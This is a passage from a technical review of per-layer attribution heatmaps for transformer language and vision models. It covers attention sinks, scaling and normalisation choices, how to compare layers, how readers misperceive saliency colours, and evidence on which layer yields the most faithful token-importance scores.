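If every layer's baseline comes from one baseline input x′, it is best to divide every cell by F(x) − F(x′), unless that difference is close to zero. Each cell then shows a share of the same change in the output, whatever the layer. If the column totals differ because each layer has its own baseline, no colour scale can make the layers comparable. For methods without a meaningful total, you can draw one map on a common scale and another with each layer normalised, and print the original column totals under the second.

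Separate colour scales can mislead readers. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) plotted how readers react to coloured words, using a separate colour scale for each panel. They warn in a footnote that this exaggerates tiny differences in one panel, where the effect was not statistically significant.

Readers also need a legend, because there is no standard for whether lighter or darker cells mean higher values. *Opening the Black Box* (Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues, 2023) uses lighter cells for more attention in one set of heatmaps and darker cells for more similarity in another.

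### Why special tokens dominate

In BERT, the brightest rows of an attention map often belong to [CLS], [SEP] or punctuation. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, heads in early layers attend more to [CLS], those in middle layers to [SEP] and those in the final layers to periods and commas. From layer 5 on, [SEP] receives more attention but matters less to the prediction. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) found that [SEP] had large attention weights but small attribution scores.

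The usual explanation is that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move puts its attention on a position whose value vector is close to zero.

In decoders, the first token usually plays this role. Researchers call tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning attention sinks. The same tokens often have massive activations, a few numbers in the hidden state that are orders of magnitude larger than normal. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the two arise in Llama and Qwen models:

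1. The first position can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text.
2. This pushes its vector in a direction that an early feed-forward network amplifies enormously.
3. The residual connection carries the huge values upwards. In the middle of the model, other layers typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to those entries.
4. Before each attention operation, normalisation shrinks the vector and leaves a nearly constant one, whichever token it came from.
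5. In some heads, the key computed from this vector matches most queries better than other keys do, which makes the position a sink.
6. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks add values of the opposite sign and the vector returns to a normal size.

Periods and newlines can also produce massive activations, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers. But the first position matters far more than which token fills it. In all seven models tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

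These changes are abrupt. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the feed-forward network in layer 2 creates the massive activations and the one in layer 31 removes them. A map based on the size of the hidden states would therefore show a bright first row from layer 2 to layer 30 for almost any text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations appear within a single layer.

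Sun and colleagues found that sinks make some heads attend more to nearby words, but that models can work without sinks or very large activations. In their tests on 7-billion-parameter models, adding a normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved text prediction, while the share of heads with sinks stayed at about 45%. Gates that depend on the current hidden state removed nearly all sinks and very large activations, with little effect on prediction. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists modified softmax functions and learned attention biases as other ways to reduce sinks.

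A sink in a trained model may still matter. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks with a value near zero, which let a head do nothing, from sinks with a larger value, which send the same information to many positions. The two look the same in an attention map. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that each component behind GPT-2's sinks is missing from some other model that still has sinks, so an explanation from one model may not apply to another.

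Sinks affect gradient maps too. Backpropagation sends gradients back along the attention weights, so a position that many later positions attend to collects gradients from all of them. Chen, Lin and Yao (*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, 2026) measured gradients at the normalised vectors that enter attention. The gradients at the first position were typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average for the next 31 positions.

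Normalisation then reduces these gradients before they reach the hidden state, most strongly where the activation is largest. The first row may therefore be bright in a map of gradients taken after normalisation and much fainter in one taken before it. Chen and colleagues used the training loss over a whole batch, so the ratio could differ for a single logit.

### What hiding them costs

Ballout and colleagues hid [CLS] and [SEP] and rescaled the remaining attention weights to make subtle patterns easier to see. This also removes information about how much the remaining words matter. The invented grid from the start shows the effect on "good":

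| Score for "good" | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole column | 60% | 55% | 45% | 20% | 0% |
| Share with [CLS] hidden | 63% | 61% | 60% | 50% | Undefined |

By layer 3, the output has come to depend mainly on the vector at [CLS]. This is the most important change in the grid, and hiding [CLS] conceals it, so "good" seems to keep most of its importance up to that layer. *A Primer in BERTology* makes the related point that conclusions based only on attention between words are not justified if the model uses its attention to special tokens.

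It is safer to keep the special row on its own colour scale, or to hide it without rescaling the other rows and print its share under each column.

In a decoder, starting the baseline input with the same token as the text can solve the problem for layer integrated gradients and conductance. The first position cannot attend to any other token, so its hidden states are identical in both runs and its score is exactly zero at every layer. The sink then no longer takes up the colour range, and the map measures what the rest of the text changed.

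### Measuring the difference between two layers

Researchers often summarise how much two columns differ in a single number. There are three common measures.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares two sets of shares, P and Q. With m_i as the average of p_i and q_i, it is:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)

The divergence is 0 when the two layers' shares are identical and 1 when no token has a share in both layers. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the measure ignores signs and column totals. In the example where a token scored 0.4 twice, the divergence is 0.17. If the scores in one layer were all exactly ten times those in the other, it would be 0.

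Ramnath and colleagues calculated this divergence after keeping only the top-scoring words in each layer, and again after removing them. Keeping only the top words can exaggerate small differences. Shares of (0.40, 0.31, 0.29) and (0.40, 0.29, 0.31) have a divergence of about 0.0005. If you keep the top two in each layer and rescale them, the divergence rises to 0.44, because the second and third tokens swap ranks and each layer keeps a different one.

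**Rank correlation** replaces the scores with their ranks. For n tokens without ties, Spearman's version is:

1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d_i is the difference between token i's two ranks. The measure ignores the size of the scores, so unimportant tokens can dominate it. Suppose two tokens out of 100 hold nearly all the importance and rank first and second in both layers, while the other 98 are in random order in each. The maps would look almost the same, but the expected correlation would be only about 0.06.

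**Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that two layers have in common. It ignores the order within the top k and all tokens below it. It also depends on text length. On average, two random rankings share 50% of their top five tokens in a 10-token text but only 2.5% in a 200-token text. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* takes the top K% of tokens instead of a fixed number, which keeps the overlap expected by chance about the same for all lengths. Some studies divide by the number of distinct tokens in the two sets combined instead of by k, which gives lower values. For two top-five lists with three tokens in common, dividing by k gives 3/5 = 0.60, and dividing by the combined count gives 3/7 = 0.43.

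None of these measures accounts for token position, so a shift to the next word counts as much as a shift to the other end of the passage.

Before comparing two layers, make sure that the scores measure the same thing. Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for methods that disagree, and most of it applies to layers as well:

- **Target:** Both columns must explain the same output. A score for the loss, for example, usually has the opposite sign from a score for the correct label, because raising that label's probability lowers the loss.
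- **Baseline:** Both must measure a change from the same starting point.
- **Units:** Both must use the same reduction to one number and the same rule for merging word pieces.
- **Normalisation:** Both must use the same divisor rule and include the same positions.
- **Approximation error:** Rerun the scores with more integration steps, since the same number of steps can be enough for one layer and too few for another.

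### How people misread the colours

Even a well-scaled map can mislead its readers. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 English sentences with randomly coloured words. The crowdworkers rated how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7.

The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly understood the map. But other factors also changed the ratings:

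- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight characters, probably because they have a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences seemed less important.
- Words with strong positive or negative meanings seemed more important, although the colours were random.
- A word's rank among the colours in its sentence mattered as well as its own colour.
- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment.

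Participants' comments suggest that some took a very light colour to mean no importance at all. This misreading is a particular risk when weak layers are drawn on a common scale.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and then with 60 people who saw real integrated-gradients scores. Of these distortions, only the one from word length appeared in all three studies, and replacing the colours with bar charts removed it.

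In the 2023 study, Jacovi and colleagues confirmed the word-length effect and found that neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. With random colours, a moderately coloured word seemed more important if the word to its left was more strongly coloured and the two formed a phrase, such as "New York". Strongly coloured neighbours from outside the phrase made the word seem less important. With real scores, the pattern differed, and some of the influence within phrases came from the right.

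Neither study tested per-layer heatmaps or expert readers. Word length may matter less in a grid, where all cells are usually the same size. But people would probably still judge colours relative to each other, and each cell is next to cells for other layers as well as other words.

### What common tools do by default

Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, uses 50 steps for layer integrated gradients by default. It returns a score for each number in the hidden states, so the user has to choose how to combine these into one score per token. If the user gives no baseline, Captum runs an input of zeros through the model to get the baseline hidden states. If the model takes token IDs as input, this puts token 0 at every position, which is padding in BERT but an exclamation mark in GPT-2.

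BertViz does not calculate attribution scores. It draws the model's raw attention weights for each layer and head, including those for special tokens.

### What a caption must state

Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist covers the output, the baseline and any changes made to the scores before display. For a per-layer heatmap, the caption should state:

- the model, the text or number of texts, and the exact output explained;
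- the method, its baseline and the number of integration steps;
- which hidden state each column shows, and what layer 0 means;
- how each cell became one number, including the treatment of signs, word pieces and heads;
- which positions are missing, and whether the remaining scores were rescaled;
- whether the layers share one scale, with the column totals if they do not;
- what the colours mean, and the limits at which they were clipped.

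## Whether the layer nearest the output gives the most faithful scores

To see which words mattered, readers have to choose a column of the map. They often choose the last one because it is closest to the model's decision. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, note that early studies used the last layer's attention weights as a map of token importance. Mersha and Kalita criticise existing methods for "final-layer bias".

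### The case for late layers

Fewer operations lie between a late hidden state and the output, so there are fewer places where a gradient can misestimate that state's effect. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained a BERT classifier whose readout is a single linear map from the final [CLS] vector to the logits. Gradient times activation is exact for such a map, apart from its bias. At layer 0, the same calculation passes through twelve layers of attention, normalisation and activation functions. Methods such as LRP and DecompX make new approximations in each of these layers.

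Late hidden states may also hold more of the information that matters for the task. In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) argue that explanations at the embeddings are often confusing because information gets muddled as it passes through the layers. They cite *A Primer in BERTology*, which links the lower layers to word order, the middle layers to syntax and the final layers to the task. Scores from a later layer would leave out early-layer information unrelated to the task.

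However, this argument works only if the early layers' scores are inaccurate. An accurate score at layer 0 would exclude information that had no effect on the output, so skipping the early layers could not improve it. The advantage of late layers is that current methods can score them more accurately.

### Faithful to the upper layers or to the whole model

An accurate score for a late hidden state describes f_l, the network above layer l. Readers usually want to know how the whole model used the words, which is a different question. The chain rule shows the difference:

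∂F/∂x_i = Σ_t (∂f_l/∂h_l(t)) (∂h_l(t)/∂x_i)

The left side is the effect of a small change in input token i. Scores at layer l use only the factor ∂f_l/∂h_l(t), which describes how the output depends on the vector at position t. The factor ∂h_l(t)/∂x_i describes how that vector depends on token i, and it involves only the layers below. Reading row t as word t ignores this second factor, which is the mistake in the "not good" example.

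Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the scores are correct but don't show which inputs each hidden number came from. A small network adds the inputs 3, 4, 5 and 2. One hidden number holds 3 + 4 = 7, another holds 5 + 2 = 7, and the output is 14. Integrated gradients correctly gives 7 to each hidden number, so the two scores are identical. Geiger and colleagues stress that this is a limit of any single importance value, not a flaw in integrated gradients.

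### When the output reads one position

The gap between the two kinds of faithfulness is widest in the last column of a model with one readout position, p. All the credit in that column goes to p, whatever the text:

1. The output is F(x) = r(h_L(p)), where r is the readout. No other final hidden state appears in this formula.
2. If t is any other position, you can change h_L(t) in any way without changing the output. The gradient ∂f_L/∂h_L(t) is therefore zero everywhere, not only at the actual hidden state.
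3. Gradient times activation, layer integrated gradients and conductance all multiply by this gradient, so they give position t a score of zero. LRP also gives it zero, because it divides the logit only among the numbers that r uses.
4. Activation patching replaces a hidden state with the one from another run, on a text x′, and measures how the output changes. Patching h_L(t) changes nothing. Patching h_L(p) turns the output into F(x′), so it accounts for the whole difference between the two runs.
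5. If a method satisfies completeness and uses x′ as its baseline, the score at p must be F(x) − F(x′).

The same result holds for any method that gives a hidden state a score of zero when it cannot change the output. In a modern decoder, the normalisation failure described earlier can also blank out the score at p. Attention weights and vector lengths can be nonzero for hidden states that cannot change the output, so they can colour the other cells, but those colours do not measure an effect on the output.

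The last column is then perfectly faithful to f_L but useless for ranking words, because dividing it by its total gives 1 at the readout position and 0 everywhere else for every text. A better attribution method would give the same result.

Geiger and colleagues studied a classifier that judged whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with words such as "every", "some" and "no". They reported integrated gradients for the first layer because later layers tended to concentrate importance on [CLS]. To check the scores, they used sentence pairs that differed in exactly one position, where the differing words should matter most. The scores at that position were positive on average and differed significantly from those at a randomly chosen position where the words matched (p < 0.00001).

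They also patched hidden states at layers 1 to 11, leaving out the last layer. In one experiment, they looked for where the model stores the relation between the objects of the two sentences, which depends on two adjectives and two nouns. The best match was at layer 4, in the vector at the first sentence's adjective. It held only for a subset of their examples, but it suggests that an important intermediate result can form well below the last layer. In a heatmap, this result would appear in a row labeled only with that adjective, even though it depends on all four words.

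### One layer before the end

At layer L − 1, the other positions can affect the output again, but only through the last layer's attention. For a single head, let a_j be the weight that p gives to position j, v_j the value vector there, k_j the key, q the query at p, d the length of the key, and o the head's output. A small change in the hidden state at j changes the output of the head by about:

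a_j × [change in v_j + (v_j − o) × (q · change in k_j) / √d]

The first term is the effect of moving different information from j, and the second is the effect of moving more or less of it. Both are multiplied by a_j, so if p gives a position almost no attention in any head, that position's gradient at this layer is almost zero.

Patching can give a different result because it replaces the whole vector. If a position has a weight of 0.01 and the new vector's key raises its attention score (the number that goes into the softmax) by 5, the weight rises to about 0.60. A gradient map and a patching map must agree about the unread positions in the last column, but they can differ widely one column earlier.

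Last-layer attention can explain only part of the output, because the readout position has already collected information in the layers below, and the residual connection carries this information past the last attention step. In the invented grid at the start, the vector at [CLS] already accounts for 0.60 of the score at layer 3, so the last layer's attention to other positions can explain only the remaining 0.40. Last-layer attention still seems like a reasonable explanation because, as the formula shows, it is the only remaining route from the other positions to the output.

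A word can determine the label and get no attention in the last layer, because its information reached [CLS] in an earlier layer. Last-layer attention also has the general problems of raw attention maps, which may be why its correlation with blank-out was only 0.29 in Abnar and Zuidema's model.

### Mean pooling and span answers

Some classifiers average all the final hidden states before predicting a label, which is called mean pooling. With a linear readout w and n positions, the logit is:

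F(x) = (1/n) Σ_t w · h_L(t) + bias

Each position's score in the last column is w · h_L(t) / n, so any cell in that column can be bright. The scores add up exactly to the logit minus the bias, but they still measure the contributions of positions rather than words.

For example, suppose two words have the embeddings 4 and 2, and a layer adds half of the first number to the second. The hidden states are then 4 and 4, and their average is 4. The last column gives each position a score of 2. But the average, written in terms of the embeddings, is 0.75 × 4 + 0.5 × 2, so the first word contributes 3 and the second only 1. If the layers mixed the tokens until all the final vectors were the same, the last column would give every position the same score, whatever the text.

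In a model that answers questions by marking a span, the last layer's scores depend on which output you explain. The logit for starting the answer at position p uses only the final vector at p, so that position gets all the credit, as in a [CLS] classifier. The probability of starting at p also depends on the other positions, because the softmax normalizes over all of them. Suppose three positions have start probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Raising their logits slightly, one at a time, changes the top candidate's probability at rates of 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07 per unit of logit.

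The last column then shows the chosen answer and competing answers, which have negative effects. If the map uses absolute values or vector lengths, a strong competing answer looks like evidence for the chosen one. If the softmax covers only the passage, the words of the question score zero, even though a different question could have led to a different answer. The last column therefore shows where the model found the answer but little about why it chose that answer.

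| Output explained | Final hidden states that can affect it | What the last column shows |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of a [CLS] classifier, or next-token logit of a decoder | The readout position | The same picture for every text |
| Logit of a classifier with mean pooling | All positions | How far each final vector supports the label |
| Start logit at one position | That position | The position you chose to explain |
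| Start probability at one position | All candidate positions | That position and its rivals |

### Scoring final states that the model never reads

*NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) uses the last layer in a way that seems to conflict with the proof. It applies the classifier to the final vector at every position, as if each were [CLS], and takes the logit for the predicted label. It then multiplies this logit by the length of the word's input embedding, because rare and informative words tend to have longer embeddings.

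The table gives the average drop in the predicted label's probability after removing the highest-scoring tokens, so higher is better. The models are BERT and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

| Method | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, MNLI | Llama 2, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.256 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.220 |
| Embedding length only | 0.311 | 0.393 | 0.299 |
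| Classifier output only | 0.364 | 0.566 | 0.341 |
| NormXLogit | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.341 |
| DecompX | 0.574 | 0.585 | Not tested |

NormXLogit beat integrated gradients in all three columns, although changing any of the final vectors that the model doesn't use for its prediction would not have changed that prediction. This is possible because the test removes input tokens, not final hidden states. All positions go through the same layers, so training the model to put positive information into [CLS] probably also affects how it represents the word "good" at that word's own position. The final vector there can then help show what the word contributed.

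The scores are therefore evidence about the input words, not about how the last layer works. DecompX, which follows the contributions through every layer, did better than NormXLogit on both tasks with BERT.

The results also give little support to the reasoning behind the method. Abbasi and colleagues argue that important tokens have final vectors similar to [CLS], so the classifier should give them a high logit for the predicted label. For a task that predicts a number, however, their formula gives the highest scores to tokens whose output is furthest from the prediction, and it still did well. On a sentence-similarity task, removing the tokens it scored highest lowered BERT's correlation with the correct ratings to 0.281, compared with 0.370 for integrated gradients and 0.457 for random scores.

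Abbasi and colleagues also applied the output step to each layer of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and checked whether the scores picked out the word that determines a grammatical form. The scores for the correct form matched this word better in higher layers. But the best match came from the scores for the word "plural", which was not one of the answer options. At layer 7, these scores had an average precision of 0.50 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.35 for embedding length alone. Scores can do well on this test by finding number-related words, even if the model did not use those words to choose its answer.

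### Scoring from the middle layers

Hou and Castanon start from hidden states that do affect the output and try to trace their scores back to the words. Their method uses Grad-CAM, which they compute as gradient times activation with negative totals set to zero:

1. Compute the scores of the hidden states at layer l.
2. Apply RoBERTa's language-model head, the part that predicts masked words, to each hidden state. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
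3. Keep the probabilities of the tokens that occur in the text, and optionally only the highest of these.
4. Use these probabilities as weights to pass each hidden state's scores to the tokens.

For example, if a hidden state scores 2 and the head gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "not" a probability of 0.1, "good" gets 1.2 and "not" gets 0.2.

The tests used RoBERTa-base, which has twelve layers, on SST-2 and on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. The revealing test started with a fully masked text and restored the tokens from most to least important. The hiding test masked the most important tokens first. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, so a good method has a high value for revealing and a low one for hiding.

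| Method | SST-2: revealing / hiding | AG News: revealing / hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.748 / 0.770 | 0.829 / 0.841 |
| Grad-CAM, layer 0 | 0.797 / 0.713 | 0.853 / 0.804 |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 6 | 0.854 / 0.617 | 0.895 / 0.739 |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, best other layer | 0.867 / 0.609 (layer 7) | 0.879 / 0.774 (layer 9) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 / 0.756 | 0.897 / 0.661 |
| Shapley value sampling | Not tested | 0.905 / 0.567 |

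The improvement over layer 0 is large on both datasets. Hou and Castanon conclude that the later layers matter most for classification, but their best layers were 5 to 8 on SST-2 and 6, 8 and 9 on AG News. "Later layers" here means the layers above a middle layer, not the last hidden states.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the layer, because the layer-0 scores did not go through the language-model head. The head was trained on the last layer, so it is also likely to work better on some layers than others. It shows which tokens a vector resembles rather than which ones shaped it. The comparison with integrated gradients on SST-2 is also weak, because those scores came from a larger model, RoBERTa-large.

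When Hou and Castanon used plain gradients instead of Grad-CAM, the benefit on AG News depended on the exact layer. Layer 6 scored 0.891 for revealing and 0.716 for hiding, better than the embeddings' 0.883 and 0.765. Layer 7 was worse than the embeddings on both tests, with 0.847 and 0.774.

Shapley value sampling, which adds the input tokens in random orders and measures how the output changes, did best on AG News. Integrated gradients at the input also beat every decoded layer there. Hou and Castanon object that such methods have an advantage because they probe the model in much the same way as the tests. Such methods are also much slower, whereas decoded Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass. The results are good evidence that middle layers can improve a fast gradient method, but not that they give better scores than the input in general.

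Their other test counts how many of the most important words different categories share. The top 50 words for "World" and "Sports" had none in common under decoded Grad-CAM at layer 6, but 20 in common under Shapley sampling, including "Reuters" and "yesterday". A model could really use "Reuters" for both categories, even though distinct lists look more sensible, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. That may be why Shapley sampling did badly on it after doing best in the hiding test.

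### Skipping the early layers in image models

Mehri and colleagues found similar benefits in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Instead of choosing one layer, they apply an attribution method A to the upper part of the network from several starting points and add up the maps:

SkipPLUS = Σ A(f_l)(H_l), for l from L/2 (rounded up) to L − 1

In a twelve-layer model, the sum covers the hidden states after layers 6 to 11. It leaves out the final hidden states, where a single readout position would receive all the attribution. A version called PLUS starts the sum at the embeddings instead.

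Mehri and colleagues tested two models on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a third on 2,000 bone X-rays. They removed patches completely rather than painting over them, and measured how accuracy and the probability of the correct label changed. For the photographs, they also checked how well the maps matched the outline of the object, which tests plausibility.

DecompX with SkipPLUS did better than the other methods in nearly all the tests. It was only competitive with the best method when restoring patches to EVA Large, one of the two models tested on photographs. DecompX alone gave noisy maps when it started from the early layers. When Mehri and colleagues dropped those layers one at a time, the best starting points were the first layer and the middle one.

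Restoring patches was a weak test because random scores did well on it. Vision transformers can often recognise an object from a random selection of patches, so restoring patches in many different orders quickly produces the correct label. Removing the top-scoring patches distinguished good scores from random ones more clearly.

Mehri and colleagues also explain why rollout often fails in these models. Rollout multiplies small numbers at every layer, so the result can shrink almost to zero, which they call vanishing attributions. ALTI with rollout produced almost entirely blank maps for ViT Base and did worse than random scores, but it was competitive on EVA Large. GlobEnc's scores, by contrast, vanished only on EVA Large.

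In the original definition of rollout, however, each row of every matrix adds up to 1, so each row of the product does too. Individual patches can end up with tiny shares, but the row keeps its total. The total can vanish only if a variant leaves out this scaling, or if the method cuts off every score in a row and leaves only zeros. If each row added up to only 0.5, for example, about 0.02% of the total would remain after twelve layers. Adding the maps instead of multiplying them avoids this, because a near-zero map from one layer does not erase the others.

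Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, search for the best starting layer instead of fixing it at the midpoint. They multiply attention weights by their gradients, add up the results from a starting layer to the last layer, and choose the starting layer with the highest faithfulness score on a validation set. They compared this method with others on five image datasets by measuring how well the importance of random groups of pixels correlated with the change in output when those pixels were replaced.

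FocusViT had the highest correlation on every dataset, but its values ranged only from 0.034 to 0.156, compared with 0 to 0.046 for Rollout. Ali, Raza and colleagues do not report which layers the search chose or how the method performs without skipping any, so the small improvement could come from the gradients rather than the choice of layers. The search also tunes the map to a removal test, so good results on similar tests are less surprising.

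### Why middle layers can do best

These results make sense if two kinds of error change with depth in opposite directions. Approximation error is largest at layer 0, where the method has to work through the whole network, and shrinks at later layers. The error from treating each position as its original word is zero at layer 0 and grows as the tokens mix. In a classifier with one readout position, the scores at the last layer don't usefully rank the tokens. The total error of an imperfect method could therefore be smallest in the middle layers.

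None of the experiments measured the two errors separately, so this is only a likely explanation. It fits the AG News results, where the methods that ran the model many times did best at the input. It also suggests that the best layer depends on the method, the model and the amount of mixing, so there is no reason to expect layer 6 or 7 to be best in every twelve-layer model.

All these tests remove or restore parts of the input, so they measure how well a layer's scores rank words or patches for the whole model. A middle layer's success is evidence that its scores rank them well. It doesn't show that the scores describe the network above that layer more accurately, because none of the tests changed the hidden states the scores belong to.

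### Errors in the late layers

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) suggests that late layers can also be a major source of error. Its opening example shows that LRP can assign more relevance to a number just because it is closer to the output. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets 12 and the other two numbers get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 instead. In both cases, setting any one of the three numbers to zero would lower the output by 24.

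The study then compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which freezes the attention weights and so avoids passing relevance through the softmax. For BERT-base on two sets of movie reviews, it correlates each method's scores with leave-one-out scores, the change in the logit when one token is masked. It also measures the gap between two orders of removal, as in the MACS test. Higher values are better in both tests.

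| Method | SST: leave-one-out correlation | SST: removal gap | IMDB: leave-one-out correlation | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

To find where the difference came from, the researchers replaced AttnLRP's rule with CP-LRP's in one layer at a time, then in growing groups of layers from either end. The correlation with leave-one-out improved most when they changed the middle and later layers. On SST, changing a single layer helped most around layers 6 and 10.

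This experiment complicates the argument for starting halfway up, though it doesn't show which column of a map is best, because its scores always belong to the input tokens. A score taken at layer 6 avoids the approximations in the first six layers but still passes through the upper six, where much of the softmax error arose in this experiment. If the same is true of other models, skipping the early layers must help mainly by avoiding other errors, such as those from normalisation or the feed-forward networks. DecompX does not pass scores through the softmax, so its improvement in vision transformers must have another cause.

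The choice of test matters here too, because a layer that looks best when you remove one word at a time may not be best when you remove many. On SST, switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP raises the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.52 but slightly reduces the removal gap. Leave-one-out itself has a smaller removal gap than either version of LRP, especially on the longer IMDB reviews. This may be the redundancy problem that also affects Value Zeroing, since long reviews often repeat the same opinion.

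## What published layer-by-layer maps have found

Many published layer-by-layer maps are of BERT models that answer questions or classify texts. Researchers often find that importance moves from the words of the question towards the answer in deeper layers. Part of this pattern probably reflects what the models learned, but part follows from how they compute their output or how researchers calculated the scores.

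### From question words to the answer

The most systematic evidence comes from Ramnath and colleagues, who trained BERT-base on two question-answering datasets, SQuAD, whose passages have 100 to 300 words, and DuoRC, whose passages are film plots averaging 500 words. At each layer, they took the five passage words with the highest layer integrated gradients scores and sorted them into three categories: words in the answer, words that also occur in the question, and context words, which are words in a five-word window around the answer. The table shows the percentage of the top five in each category.

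| Layer | SQuAD: answer | SQuAD: question | SQuAD: context | DuoRC: answer | DuoRC: question | DuoRC: context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 22.9 | 9.5 | 35.1 | 17.9 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 32.4 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 41.2 | 10.6 | 31.1 |
| 8 | 30.8 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 40.4 | 8.5 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 34.3 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 43.9 | 5.6 | 15.9 |
| 11 | 34.6 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 44.4 | 6.0 | 33.7 |

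They conclude that the early layers connect the question with the passage, while the later layers draw on context and strengthen the answer.

The changes on SQuAD are fairly small. Between layers 0 and 11, the answer's share of the top five words rose by about 0.4 of a word, and the question words' share fell by about 0.5. The answer, its neighbours and the question words together make up 59% of the top five at layer 0 and 60% at layer 11, so the answer and its neighbours gained almost exactly what the question words lost.

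The trend is also uneven. On SQuAD, the share of question words rises back to 18.9% at layer 8. On DuoRC, the share of context words halves between layers 7 and 10, then doubles at layer 11. Ramnath and colleagues say the role of context grows with depth on both datasets, but the DuoRC figures don't fit this. The model also did much worse on DuoRC, where its F1 score (the overlap between its answers and the correct ones) was 54.8, compared with 88.7 on SQuAD. Many of the DuoRC maps are therefore probably for wrong answers.

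Answer words were the largest category at every layer, including layer 0. A score at layer 0 measures the effect of an early vector on the final prediction, and changing the answer's own words affects whether the model selects them. Their high scores therefore do not mean that the model had already found the answer at that layer. In one example, the question is why the football club Polonia was relegated, and the answer is "disastrous financial situation". "Disastrous" and "situation" scored highly in the first three and the last three layers. "Polonia", "relegated" and "because" stood out in the first three.

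Ramnath and colleagues also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between every pair of layers, averaged over 1,000 questions. When they kept only the top two words in each layer, the divergence ranged from 0.08 to 0.72 on SQuAD and from 0.23 to 0.89 on DuoRC. When they removed the top two words instead, it never exceeded 0.28. They conclude that a layer's function shows only in its top few words.

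Much of this gap could come from the measure, since keeping only the top words can exaggerate small differences. The many words below the top two have small, similar shares, so their divergence stays low. Two noisy copies of the same map could therefore show a gap in the same direction.

In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) plotted BERT's hidden states in two dimensions and trained small classifiers to detect various kinds of information at each layer. In the early layers, words clustered by topic. In the middle layers, they clustered by their relation in the passage, such as "detention" with the countries that use it as a punishment. The question then moved close to the relevant sentence, and finally the answer separated from the other words. The classifiers recognised the relevant sentence best in the upper layers. These results suggest a different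 order from the one reported by Ramnath and colleagues, who place the interaction between question and passage in the first layers.

For SQuAD, "relevant" meant the sentence containing the answer, so the classifier could not separate matching the question from finding the answer. But the two studies can both be right. Once attention has copied information out of a position, the output depends less on that position, as in the "not good" model, even if later layers keep using the information. A falling share of question words is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer uses information from the question.

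### Why rival numbers gain importance

One of Ramnath and colleagues' results seemed to contradict the model's accuracy. They looked at "how many" and "how much" questions, where other numbers in the passage could be mistaken for the answer. In one example, the answer to how many Super Bowl appearances the Broncos have made is "eight", but "four" and "second" also scored high in the later layers.

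Ramnath and colleagues calculated what share of a passage's numbers ranked in the top five by attribution at each layer. For 799 SQuAD questions, the share rose from 5.6% at layer 0 to 17.7% at layer 10, then fell to 15.5% at layer 11. For 310 DuoRC questions, it rose from 12.9% at layer 0 to 22.6% at layer 11. The model still got 87% of these SQuAD questions exactly right, and it was more confident on questions with several numbers in the passage (86.5%) than on other kinds of questions (80.4%). The paper leaves open why the model does so well on these questions when more of the passage's numbers rank highly in the later layers.

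Part of the increase may come from the answer itself, because the ratio appears to include the correct number. In a passage with ten numbers, a rise of ten percentage points means one more number in the top five, and that number could be the answer.

The model's readout may offer another explanation, which the paper does not consider. Rival words lower the answer's start probability, as in the earlier example of a span answer. Suppose the final hidden states give the answer a start logit of 12, a rival number 8, and eight other words 0 each. The answer then has a probability of 98% and the rival 2%.

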